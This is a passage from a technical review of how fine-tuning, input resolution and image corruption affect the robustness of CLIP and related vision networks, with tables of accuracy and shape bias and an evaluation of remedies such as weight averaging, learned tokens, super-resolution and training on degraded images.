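| Tip-Adapter | 0.579 | 0.487 |

Contrastive fine-tuning keeps the image-text matching objective from CLIP's pre-training. It used the same ImageNet photographs as ordinary fine-tuning but reduced shape bias by only 8% as much for ViT-B/32 and 20% as much for ViT-B/16. Tu and colleagues conclude that the photographs are probably not the main reason for the loss of shape bias, and suggest that the link between images and text maintains it. The last two rows are weaker evidence on this question because CoOp and Tip-Adapter leave the image encoder unchanged. CoOp learns better prompts, and Tip-Adapter adds a store of labelled examples.

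The second comparison covers seven pairs of fine-tuned networks. The networks in each pair have the same architecture and source of pre-training data, but one has a 224-pixel input and the other a larger one. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet in percent.

| Network | Larger input | Shape bias, 224 px | Shape bias, larger input | Stylized, 224 px | Stylized, larger input |
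|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, LAION | 336 px | 0.51 | 0.42 | 32 | 28 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 336 px | 0.47 | 0.41 | 31 | 27 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 384 px | 0.43 | 0.35 | 25 | 23 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION | 384 px | 0.45 | 0.33 | 22 | 21 |
| ConvNeXt-B, LAION | 384 px | 0.38 | 0.31 | 21 | 17 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 336 px | 0.45 | 0.39 | 30 | 24 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 384 px | 0.41 | 0.35 | 23 | 22 |

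Shape bias was lower with the larger input in all seven pairs, by 0.08 on average. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was the same in two pairs and one or two points higher with the larger input in the other five. Accuracy on stylised images, however, was lower with the larger input. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, for example, scored 88% on ordinary photographs at both sizes, but 30% on stylised ones at 224 pixels and 24% at 336. The pattern also appeared in ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, so it does not depend on how a vision transformer divides an image into patches.

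An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, contains the same seven pairs, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The networks are public releases, and their training may differ in more than input size. Ordinary fine-tuning gave ViT-B/16 a shape bias of 0.345 in the first table, as low as those of the 384-pixel versions in the second. Unless that network also had a larger input, the details of fine-tuning matter about as much as the resolution. If the test pictures come at a fixed 224 pixels, as those of ImageNet-C do, the software had to enlarge them for the larger inputs, which could account for part of the gap.

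The largest changes on the two measures also occurred in different pairs. ViT-B/32 had the largest drop in shape bias (0.12) but lost only one point on stylised images. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost six points on stylised images, the most of any network, but had one of the smallest drops in shape bias (0.06). If shape bias determined how well a network performs without texture, the two losses should rise and fall together. The results show no sign of such a link, but seven pairs with rounded scores are too little evidence to settle the question.

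### Fine texture and high frequencies

The usual argument that shape bias should matter on degraded images comes from Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Patterns with few cycles across the picture (low frequencies) carry gradual changes in brightness, such as the contrast between a dark animal and a pale background, while those with many cycles (high frequencies) carry fine detail such as fur.

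A picture S pixels wide can hold at most S/2 cycles across its width, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. The limit is 112 cycles at 224 pixels and 8 at 16 pixels, so shrinking a photograph to 16 pixels removes all patterns finer than 8 cycles across its width.

Blur removes fine patterns more gradually. A Gaussian blur of width σ leaves a pattern whose cycles are p pixels long with this fraction of its original contrast:

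exp(−2π²σ²/p²).

After a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 0.7% of its contrast, one that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 29%, and one that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 93%. An animal's fur disappears, but its broad form remains. A network that recognises the animal by its fur should therefore make more mistakes on blurred images than one that relies on its form. Noise covers fine patterns with random ones instead of removing them, but it should also hurt the texture-based network more.

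The same arithmetic suggests why a larger input might lower shape bias. A 384-pixel input can hold up to 192 cycles, so fine-tuning at that size exposes the network to textures that a 224-pixel input cannot represent. If those textures help classify the training photographs, the network will probably learn to use them. The results from the seven pairs of networks fit this explanation, but Tu and colleagues did not measure which frequencies the networks use.

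Both ideas predate CLIP. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Geirhos and colleagues (2018) linked texture bias to performance on corrupted images, and Yin and colleagues (2019) analysed robustness by separating the effects of low and high frequencies.

The distinction between shape and texture only partly matches the distinction between low and high frequencies. A giraffe's patches are a coarse texture that remains visible under a good deal of blur, while the thin lines of a sketch show only shape and lie largely in the high frequencies. A network could therefore have a strong shape bias and still fail on blurred images because it relies on sharp outlines.

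Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found that biases such as shape bias do not reliably predict a network's robustness. Results on CLIP are consistent with this. Tu and colleagues measured a higher shape bias for ViT-B/32 than for ViT-B/16 (0.575 against 0.473), but in LR0.FM, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was slightly less robust than ViT-B/16 at both 16 and 32 pixels. Larger networks in LR0.FM were generally more robust, but of two CLIP models pre-trained on the same 80 million pairs, the larger ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 0.54, 0.09 lower than that of ViT-B/32.

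Hwang and colleagues' CLIP models gained 20 to 24 points on ImageNet-C after fine-tuning, although they had presumably lost shape bias, as Tu and colleagues' models did. This is the strongest evidence against the account. The gain is an average, so the models could still have become worse on blur or pixelation. But the account predicts that they would become worse on noise too, and losses on all three would be hard to reconcile with an average gain that large.

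### Low resolution, layer by layer

Pathak and colleagues measured how low resolution changes the features inside one zero-shot network, EVA-CLIP's ViT-B/16. At each layer, they calculated the straight-line distance between the features at a reduced resolution and those at 224×224. The features differed most in the early layers, and the differences shrank as the resolution increased.

A plausible reason is that early layers respond to local detail such as edges, which a tiny source image lacks, while later layers combine information from the whole image. It is not entirely clear what the experiment compared, though, because the paper refers to models "trained at different resolutions", while the rest of the benchmark tests released networks without retraining them. If the researchers did train separate networks, some of the differences would come from the training.

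Features in the deeper layers can also stay similar without still distinguishing the classes. Pathak and colleagues mapped the same network's final features for Food101 in two dimensions, and the classes overlapped at 16 and 32 pixels. Suppose, for example, that the features of a cat and a dog are (10, 1) and (10, −1) in sharp photographs and (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) in tiny ones. The cat's features have moved by only 0.9, and the cosine similarity between their sharp and tiny versions is 0.996, but the difference between the cat's and the dog's features has shrunk by 90%.

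Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend with depth in a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each feature, they divided the change that a corruption caused in the feature by the change it caused in the image:

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − x̂‖.

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the corrupted image, and z and ẑ are the feature's values on x and x̂. The feature counts as robust if D is below a chosen threshold. Under Gaussian noise and fog, the share of robust features was high in the first stage of the network and fell steadily through the later stages.

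The two results do not necessarily conflict. Pathak and colleagues measured how much a whole layer's output changes, while Yang and colleagues counted how many individual features barely change. The architectures and the types of image damage also differ. Noise affects every pixel and can disturb each later stage, whereas a tiny source image mainly lacks the detail that early layers detect. Until someone applies the same measure to both networks, the finding that early layers are affected most is best read as applying to one transformer on small images.

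### Embeddings that move closer together

The overlap of the food classes has a counterpart in a more systematic study of corrupted images. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, examined the final vectors, or embeddings, that zero-shot CLIP computes for images. If z̄_c is the average embedding of class c, z̄ the average of all images and C the number of classes, the spread between classes is

V_between = (1/C) Σ ‖z̄_c − z̄‖².

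The spread within classes, V_within, is the average squared distance of the images from the centre of their own class. On all 15 standard corruptions, V_within and the spread between classes both shrank as the corruption became more severe, so images became more alike both within and between classes. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse.

They explain it with a simplified model of two classes. Each image has a class signal with squared length m and unrelated features with squared length i. A corruption of severity s adds a shift that is the same for every image, with squared length s²d, and random noise with squared length s²n. CLIP then scales the whole vector to length one, so whatever the corruption adds takes up space that the other parts had before. For a large number of images, the model gives

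V_between = m / (m + i + s²d + s²n)

V_within = (i + s²n) / (m + i + s²d + s²n).

The table shows the result for m = 20, i = 60, d = 40 and n = 10. The last column is the share of squared length due to the common shift.

| Severity s | Between classes | Within classes | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The embeddings move closer together mainly because the corruption pushes all of them in the same direction. The spread within classes shrinks only if the size of this shared shift, d, is greater than nm/i, which is 3.3 in this example. With a smaller shift, the random noise would make each class more scattered. Both spreads shrank in real CLIP models, so common corruptions probably cause large shared shifts.

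Across 76 test conditions on CIFAR-100 (15 corruptions at five severities, plus the clean images), the spread between classes correlated with accuracy at 0.98, but increasing severity would make almost any measure of damage fall along with accuracy. The spread within classes also correlated with accuracy, at 0.86, so accuracy tended to be lower when classes were more compact. Compact classes should be easier to tell apart, so this second correlation probably doesn't reflect a direct cause.

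The ratio of the two spreads is probably more informative than either spread alone. If both shrank by the same factor, a classifier retrained on the corrupted images could separate the classes as well as before. In the table, the spread within classes is three times the spread between classes at severity 0 and five times at severity 2, so the classes become harder to separate. But the spread between classes falls by more than two thirds, which, taken alone, makes the loss of information look larger than it is.

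### The last layer after fine-tuning

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compares the features of zero-shot and fine-tuned networks, but only on ordinary images and natural distribution shifts. It covers 16 zero-shot CLIP encoders, versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, and less robust networks with the same architectures. The more and less robust networks differed most consistently in the last layer.

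Many of the zero-shot encoders had outlier features, a few components of the final vector with far larger values than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues measured them with kurtosis, which for a vector h with n components, mean μ and standard deviation σ is

kurtosis = (1/n) Σ ((h_i − μ)/σ)⁴.

Kurtosis raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power, so extreme values contribute most to it. Values that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of about 3, while a 512-component vector with only one nonzero component has a kurtosis of about 510. Kurtosis was well above 3 in many zero-shot models, dropped after fine-tuning, and was about 3 in networks with no effective robustness. When the researchers blended the weights of a zero-shot model with those of its fine-tuned version in varying proportions, kurtosis and effective robustness changed together.

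In OpenAI's two zero-shot CLIP ViT-B models, the direction in the final features that mattered most for classification responded to textures such as "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, it responded to more concrete things, such as tennis courts in ViT-B/32 and martial arts gyms in ViT-B/16. Zero-shot CLIP therefore represents texture prominently even though it favours shape when the two conflict. These findings are compatible because shape bias measures which cue determines the classification, not how much information the network holds about each.

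Fine-tuning had its most consistent effect in the last layer, whereas low resolution changed the early layers of EVA-CLIP most. If both patterns hold more widely, fine-tuning and low resolution mostly affect opposite ends of a network. Fine-tuning could still make small images harder to classify, for example by making the last layer depend on detail that the early layers no longer supply, but neither study tested whether it does.

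### Interventions

A correlation between a measurement and accuracy could have many causes, so the more useful experiments change the measured property and then test the network. Yang and colleagues did this with the features in the first stage of their ResNet-18. They ranked the features by how much a corruption changed them, kept either the more stable or the less stable half, and set the rest to zero. They then trained a new linear classifier on clean images. Across the 15 standard corruptions, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was smaller when they kept the more stable half.

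This shows that early features can affect the robustness of the whole network, but the gap is a flawed measure. A feature that hardly responds to anything is very stable under corruption but useless for recognition. If keeping the stable half also lowered clean accuracy, the gap could shrink without any gain on corrupted images.

The results of their full training method, which selects stable features and replaces the rest with altered copies, do not have this weakness. For a ResNet-50, it lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, even though clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Pathak and colleagues' remedy also worked better when it started in the early layers. Neither intervention was tested by comparing fine-tuned and zero-shot networks, so the results are more relevant to the harm from degraded images than to the harm from adaptation.

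Bao and colleagues intervened on the spread between classes. Their method adjusts the scaling weights in CLIP's normalisation layers while the network processes test images. Since the true classes are unknown at that point, it uses the network's own predictions to estimate the spread and increases that estimate. The true spread increased as well. At the highest severity on CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 44.1%, with gains on each type of degradation:

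- Gaussian noise: from 19.7% to 29.4%
- defocus blur: from 42.5% to 50.7%
- pixelation: from 23.9% to 34.4%
- JPEG compression: from 32.4% to 38.7%

However, the method also moves each class's text vector towards the average embedding of the images that the network has assigned to that class, and this could account for part of the gain. Under the paper's formula, the image average and the original text vector have equal weight after 10,000 images, the number used in each of these tests. Moving the text vectors corrects directly for a common shift, whether or not the spread between classes has increased. The experiment is good evidence that much of the information survives in the degraded images, but it does not establish that the smaller spread caused the errors.

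Contrastive fine-tuning is the closest thing to an intervention on shape bias. It preserved most of CLIP's shape bias in Tu and colleagues' comparison, and the same kind of objective avoided the average loss under natural shifts in Kim and colleagues' experiments. However, the objective changes much more than shape bias, and sketches and unusual viewpoints do not test the effect of image quality. A more direct test would compare the two fine-tuned ViT-B/32 networks, with shape biases of 0.561 and 0.401, on blurred and pixelated photographs.

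## Remedies as tests of the explanations

Remedies for lost robustness also test the explanations for it. If damaged features cause the loss, protecting the features should prevent it. If networks fail on blurred or tiny images because they have rarely trained on any, training on such images should help even when it changes every weight. Both predictions hold fairly well, but on different kinds of test image. Methods that keep a network close to its pre-trained state recover accuracy on sketches, renditions and unusual viewpoints, but there is little evidence on whether they help with degraded images. In one experiment, fine-tuning on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images by about ten points but barely improved it on noisy ones.

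### Averaging old and new weights

WiSE-FT, from Wortsman and colleagues, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then averages each weight with its old value:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Here θ₀ is the zero-shot network's weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned network's weights, and α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for anyone who knows nothing about the test images in advance. The table gives accuracies in percent for CLIP's ViT-L/14 with a 336-pixel input, and both averaged versions use α = 0.5.

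| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Linear probe, averaged with zero-shot | 83.7 | 89.6 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged with zero-shot | 86.8 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy under shift by 4.8 points and linear probing by only 0.8, so changes inside the encoder account for most of the loss, which is consistent with feature distortion. But averaging did more than reverse the loss, because the averaged network, last in the table, was more accurate than both of the networks it combines, on ImageNet as well as under shift.

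The simplest model of distortion does not predict this. In the two-input network from the theory, a head that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.954, and the correct value for the unseen input is 1. Averaging the starting and final values gives 0.927, which is worse than the fine-tuned network's 0.954. Averaging can beat both networks only if their errors partly cancel, and here both predictions are too low.

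The linear probe shows where such cancellation might come from. It shares the zero-shot model's encoder, so there are no distorted features to repair, yet averaging the two models still added 3.3 points under shift. With a shared encoder, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores. Suppose the zero-shot classifier scores the right class above a wrong one by 3, and the probe scores the wrong one higher by 1. The right class still has the higher average score. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot classifier had larger margins under shift and the probe had larger margins on ImageNet, so when the two disagreed, the average tended to follow the one that was more reliable on that data.

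Averaging all the layers works only if the two sets of weights are compatible. Averaging two networks trained from separate random initializations produces a network that does no better than guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently leaves CLIP close enough to its original weights for averaging to work. In ImageNet-RIB, where the training settings did far more damage, averaging recovered only part of the lost robustness.

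Wortsman and colleagues also found that robustness depends heavily on the settings used in ordinary fine-tuning. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, a tenfold change in learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points, but changed accuracy under distribution shift by as much as 8 points. Someone who tuned the learning rate on ImageNet alone would miss this difference. Averaging removed most of this sensitivity.

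Kim and colleagues built the averaging into their adapters, so that nobody has to store two full networks. The same algebra works for LoRA. Averaging the original matrix W₀ with the adapted one gives

(1 − α)W₀ + α(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + αBA,

so a user can get the averaged network by shrinking LoRA's addition.

The main WiSE-FT experiments cover only natural shifts. Besides the five ImageNet sets, they include satellite images, wildlife camera images, new versions of CIFAR-10 and video frames, with gains of 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. None specifically tests blur, noise or low resolution.

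It is unclear whether WiSE-FT would help or hurt on degraded images, because no one has tested it. Fine-tuning improved Hwang and colleagues' CLIP models by at least 20 points on ImageNet-C, so averaging the fine-tuned weights with the weaker zero-shot weights could reduce accuracy. The average could still beat both, as it did on ImageNet, where the fine-tuned network was also far ahead of the zero-shot one.

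### Training the classifier first

Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) is a more direct test of the feature distortion theory, because the method came from that theory. The first stage gives the head good weights before the features can change. This stage takes little compute, so the total is close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by about 10 points on average over the ten natural shifts, and by 1 point on images like the training data. It also beat full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.1, a mild shift where full fine-tuning had beaten linear probing. The features moved 10 to 100 times less than in full fine-tuning. The theory predicted both the improvement and the smaller change in features, which makes these results the best evidence that distortion matters under natural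 shifts.

CLIP is harder for the theory to explain. Wortsman and colleagues started full fine-tuning from the zero-shot classifier, a head that already worked, and the network still lost 4.8 points of accuracy under distribution shift. However, that head scored 76.6% on ImageNet, while a linear probe on the same features reached 85.2%, so the head still had a good deal to learn while the features were changing. The theory allows for some distortion in that situation but does not predict how much.

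None of the ten test sets contains artificially corrupted images. Trivedi and colleagues did test LP-FT on such images, and on CIFAR-10 it scored five points lower than full fine-tuning. LP-FT nearly eliminates feature distortion, so it should not have done worse if feature distortion were the main reason fine-tuned networks fail on degraded images.

### Keeping the pre-training objective

FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", turns each class label into a sentence, such as "a photo of a lemon", and continues training CLIP with its original image-text objective. Ordinary fine-tuning instead trains a classifier on the labels.

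Kim and colleagues point out that this objective treats some correct matches as mismatches. If a batch contains two photographs of lemons, both have the same sentence, but the objective treats each photograph and the other's sentence as a mismatch. In a batch of 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 40% of the images would share their class with at least one other. Kim and colleagues' own objective accepts several correct matches for each image.

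Contrastive fine-tuning avoided the average loss under natural shifts in Kim and colleagues' experiments and preserved most of CLIP's shape bias in Tu and colleagues' comparison. Like ordinary fine-tuning, it can change every weight in the image encoder, so the number of trainable weights cannot explain the difference. The training objective must affect how the weights change.

Fine-tuning with a contrastive objective can still reduce robustness. Wortsman and colleagues describe a similar experiment with BASIC, a larger model of the same type as CLIP. Its developers fine-tuned it with a contrastive objective on half of ImageNet, and it lost accuracy under natural shifts. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning then raised accuracy under shift by more than 7 points, so the objective alone had left substantial room for improvement. These comparisons all use natural shifts, and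 the effect of the objective on blurred or pixelated images remains untested.

### Trained tokens in a frozen network

Pathak and colleagues designed LR-TK0 specifically for low-resolution images. It leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged and adds a trained vector, called a token, to each patch vector when the image enters the transformer and again before each block (one of the network's repeated layers). In MetaCLIP's ViT-B/16, the tokens add 2 million weights to the original 150 million or so.

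Training uses two copies of the network, a teacher without the tokens and a student with them. The teacher processes a sharp image, and the student processes the same image both sharp and reduced to between 16 and 128 pixels. Training moves both of the student's outputs towards the teacher's output for that image and away from the teacher's outputs for other images. It uses no class labels and no images from the 15 test sets. An image generator produced the training images, 30 for each of 7,000 captions.

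The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 15 data sets, for two ViT-B/16 networks.

| Image size | EVA-CLIP | EVA-CLIP with tokens | MetaCLIP | MetaCLIP with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 px | 28.1 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 30.2 |
| 32 px | 53.5 | 54.1 | 47.0 | 51.0 |
| 64 px | 65.2 | 64.8 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| 128 px | 68.8 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| Full size | 69.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 67.9 |

The tokens raised accuracy at 16 and 32 pixels but lowered it by 0.6 and 1.5 points at full size. EVA-CLIP's averaged relative robustness at 16 pixels rose from 38.0 to 42.4. The gains recover only 8% of the accuracy EVA-CLIP loses between full size and 16 pixels, and 15% of what MetaCLIP loses.

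The tokens are the same for every image, so they can add a fixed correction at each position and layer but cannot restore detail that a particular picture has lost. Their success suggests that low resolution shifts the features of all images partly in the same direction, much as Bao and colleagues inferred for the standard corruptions. The tokens also narrowed the gap between the two networks at 16 pixels from 4.7 points to 1.1, so a fixed correction must have supplied MetaCLIP with some of the advantage that EVA-CLIP had on tiny images.

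#### Training the weights instead

In a second experiment, Pathak and colleagues also updated EVA-CLIP's pre-trained weights, using the same kind of training with 50 pictures per caption. The scores are averages of relative robustness.

| What the training changed | 16 px | 32 px |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.0 | 74.4 |
| Pre-trained weights | 31.1 | 67.2 |
| Pre-trained weights and tokens | 32.8 | 68.1 |
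| Tokens only | 42.3 | 75.3 |

This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can make a network worse on low-resolution images, since the network got worse at the task it was being trained for. The drop from 38.0 to 31.1 is probably not due to a rising denominator. At full size, the token version of EVA-CLIP scores 99.1 instead of 100, so Pathak and colleagues evidently divide by the original network's clean accuracy, which stays fixed. If they did the same here, the network's accuracy on the small images fell.

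It is less clear why the scores fell. They dropped by about seven points at both sizes, which could mean that the network had become worse at recognising everything, perhaps because it adapted to generated pictures. The results do not include the tuned network's accuracy on sharp images, which would help test this. The paper's text also describes training the last four blocks at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, but the table caption calls it end-to-end fine-tuning. If only the last four blocks changed, the training may have altered the wrong part of the network.

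#### Early and late blocks

Pathak and colleagues argue that low resolution harms early blocks most, and they tested this by adding the tokens only from a certain block onward, with none added to the patches on entry. The count in the second column is based on the network's 12 blocks.

| First block with tokens | Blocks with tokens | Relative robustness, 16 px | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 42.4 | 4.4 |
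| 5 | 7 | 41.4 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 39.6 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 1 | 38.4 | 0.4 |

The gain is largest when the tokens start early, but starting early also means using more tokens. The gain per block is nearly constant, at 0.37, 0.49, 0.40 and 0.40 points, so the experiment can't show whether early blocks matter more or whether more tokens are better. A fair test would add tokens to one block at a time.

Visual prompt tuning is a more helpful comparison. It adds 50 trained vectors to the sequence of patches before the first block and nothing later. With the same training, it scored 42.6 at 16 pixels, as good as adding tokens in every block. Intervening at the start is evidently enough for the smallest images, although the extra vectors also pass through the later blocks and can affect the computation there. At 32 pixels, prompt tuning was slightly worse than the unmodified network on the weighted average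 (64.1 against 64.8), while LR-TK0 reached 66.4.

### Super-resolution before classification

Super-resolution software changes the image without changing the network. If smooth, interpolated images are the main problem, sharper ones should help. Pathak and colleagues tried five programs with EVA-CLIP's ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 15 data sets. The results for Inf-DiT, the newest kind of program in the comparison, cover only the two smallest sizes.

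| Software | 16 px | 32 px | 64 px | 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (interpolation) | 25.0 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| BSRGAN | 8.8 | 26.9 | 49.4 | 61.9 |
| ESRGAN | 10.0 | 28.9 | 52.4 | 63.2 |
| SwinIR | 12.7 | 34.3 | 55.6 | 64.2 |
| AddSR | 15.0 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| Inf-DiT | 20.9 | 48.0 | – | – |

Every program lowered accuracy at every size tested. A 16-pixel image contains so little information that the programs have to make up most of the detail the network then classifies. LR-TK0 reached 28.4% accuracy with the same image preparation.

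The losses at 128 pixels are more surprising, because interpolation barely reduces accuracy at that size and the task should be easy for the programs. A processing error may be part of the explanation. The code in the paper's appendix appears to normalise the colours of the enlarged image twice before it reaches EVA-CLIP. If the experiments also did this, the programs may be better than these figures suggest.

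Even without that doubt, the test would be weak evidence about interpolation, because errors by the software could outweigh any benefit from sharper edges. Super-resolution did help somewhat in *Res-Bench*, where the images started at 224 pixels. It seems to help when the source still holds most of the relevant detail, and to do harm when the software has to infer what the object is.

### Fine-tuning on degraded images

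If a mismatch between training and test images causes the errors, training on degraded images should reduce them. Three studies from 2026 tried this, and none found the kind of damage that Pathak and colleagues saw when they trained EVA-CLIP's weights.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 correctly classified 64.9% of 1,000 new blurred photographs. Fine-tuning on images with a mild Gaussian blur (1 pixel wide) raised this to 72.5%, and fine-tuning with a 4-pixel blur raised it to 75.3%. Accuracy on sharp photographs barely changed. Before fine-tuning, the network already ranked the right class in its top ten for 90.3% of the blurred photographs. The blurred images evidently still held much of the necessary information, and fine-tuning mainly improved the network's use of it.

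The gain did not carry over from blur to noise or from noise to blur. This counts against the idea that blurred training images teach a network to rely on shape in general, since that should help with noise too. The strength of the damage mattered less than its type. In the paper's chart, where the test images had the strongest blur, training on mildly blurred images still produced almost three quarters of the full gain.

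Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on 20,000 ImageNet photographs and JPEG-compressed copies of them. With f for the original encoder, f′ for the tuned one and x̃ for the compressed copy of x, their method minimises

−cos(f′(x), f′(x̃)) − λ cos(f(x), f′(x)),

averaged over the photographs. The first term makes a photograph and its compressed copy produce similar embeddings. The second keeps the embeddings of sharp photographs close to the originals, and λ sets its weight.

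Liu and colleagues measured stability by finding the smallest ball that contains all of a photograph's embeddings at several levels of compression. Before tuning, the average radius was 0.084 and zero-shot accuracy on sharp ImageNet photographs was 68.4%. The table shows both measures after tuning with four values of λ.

| λ | Average radius | Accuracy on sharp images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
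| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |

Without the second term, the embeddings became extremely stable but the network became practically useless, because an encoder can satisfy the first term by giving every image the same embedding. Stable embeddings alone therefore do not make a network robust. With λ = 1, the network kept nearly all its accuracy on sharp images, so training CLIP's own weights on degraded images does not have to ruin its zero-shot ability.

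Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy on compressed images after tuning, or results for damage other than JPEG. Compression had lowered the original network's accuracy by only 3.3 points, against 8.3 for defocus blur, so there was little to gain. They found that the loss of accuracy is roughly proportional to the radius. If the same relationship held for the tuned network, shrinking the radius from 0.084 to 0.06 would raise accuracy by about one point.

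#### Learning from a teacher that receives sharp images

Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, tested much heavier damage. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on distorted images with a two-stage method. In the first stage, a student network receives distorted images and learns to reproduce the features a frozen teacher computes from the sharp originals. The second stage fine-tunes the student on distorted images with class labels. Teacher and student start as the same ViT-B/16, pre-trained with DINO, which uses no labels or captions. The training and test images come from 100 ImageNet classes, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

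| Distortion in training and testing | Fine-tuning only | Teacher first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels set to zero | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| 90% of pixels set to zero | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| Noise, strength 0.3 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Noise, strength 0.5 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Blur, width 5 px | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Blur, width 9 px | 80.1 | 83.9 |

The teacher added between 1.3 and 3.9 points. Most of this came from matching the single vector that summarises the whole image. Adding the patch vectors and the attention pattern improved the result under the heaviest blur by only 0.4 points. The student was also trained on distorted images for 25 extra epochs, which may explain some of its lead.

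Ordinary fine-tuning also did well, which matters more for the explanations. A Gaussian blur 9 pixels wide leaves 13% of the contrast in a pattern with 8 cycles across a 224-pixel image, and almost nothing of finer patterns. Eight cycles is also the finest pattern a 16-pixel image can hold, so the two kinds of damage remove roughly similar detail. After training on blurred images, the network still chose the right one of 100 classes four times in five. The comparison with LR0.FM is loose because most of its data sets are harder and its networks had no training on the classes. A network can also learn to amplify the faint patterns that blur leaves. Still, missing detail alone seems unlikely to explain accuracies below 30% at 16 pixels.

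Training with a teacher helped more on new tasks with few labelled images. On STL-10, which has 5,000 training images, the student scored 90.4% under heavy blur and the ordinary network 86.2%. With 90% of the pixels missing, the scores were 91.0% and 69.5%. Part of the gap comes from the student's earlier training on about 130,000 distorted ImageNet photographs, which the ordinary network did not have.

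Each of these networks specialises in one distortion. Alexis and colleagues found that the student still performed better when the test images were more damaged than the training images, but they did not test a blur-trained network on noisy images. They cite *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) for the finding that training on particular corruptions does not generalise to unseen ones. The blur and noise results from 2026 agree with this finding, so the limitation seems to apply to pre-trained transformers as well as convolutional networks.

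Given these successes, it is unclear why EVA-CLIP's trained weights failed. Zero-shot classification may be more fragile because the image embeddings have to keep matching a fixed set of text embeddings, while an ordinary classifier can adjust along with the encoder. But Liu and colleagues' CLIP had the same constraint and kept its accuracy. Liu and colleagues used real photographs and mild compression, while Pathak and colleagues used generated pictures and severe shrinking, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

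### Training at several image sizes

A network trained at only one low resolution may fail at others. Pathak and colleagues tested this by training LR-TK0's tokens on progressively wider ranges of image sizes. They scored EVA-CLIP's ViT-B/16 using their weighted average of relative robustness.

| Image sizes in training | Tested at 16 px | Tested at 32 px |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens | 30.74 | 64.81 |
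| 16 to 32 px | 34.01 | 64.77 |
| 16 to 64 px | 35.28 | 66.10 |
| 16 to 128 px | 35.45 | 66.40 |
| 16 to 224 px | 35.73 | 65.91 |

Training on only the smallest images helped at 16 pixels but made no difference at 32, although 32 was at the edge of the training range. Adding images of up to 64 pixels improved the scores at both sizes, and wider ranges made little further difference. Training on mixed sizes is therefore safer than training on only the smallest.

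Several newer vision transformers also vary the scale in training, but they do so to let one network run with more or fewer patches. FlexiViT trains with randomly chosen patch sizes, NaViT accepts images of various sizes and proportions, and one version of SigLIP 2 does much the same. This training does not by itself expose the network to small pictures enlarged to a big input, since a sharp photograph cut into large patches still has its detail. Such networks could cope better with a change in input size and still fail on images from a poor source, so the two kinds of robustness need separate tests.

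LR-TK0 also partly tests whether larger inputs hurt only because the networks have never trained on enlarged images. Pathak and colleagues trained tokens for EVA-CLIP's ViT-L/14 at both 224 and 336 pixels. The tokens improved both versions, but the 336-pixel version still did worse. This favours their explanation that the extra interpolation is itself harmful. The support is weak, because the tokens are a fixed correction and recover so little of the loss at 16 pixels that a large mismatch could remain. Training all the weights of both versions on real photographs of mixed sizes would be a much stronger test.
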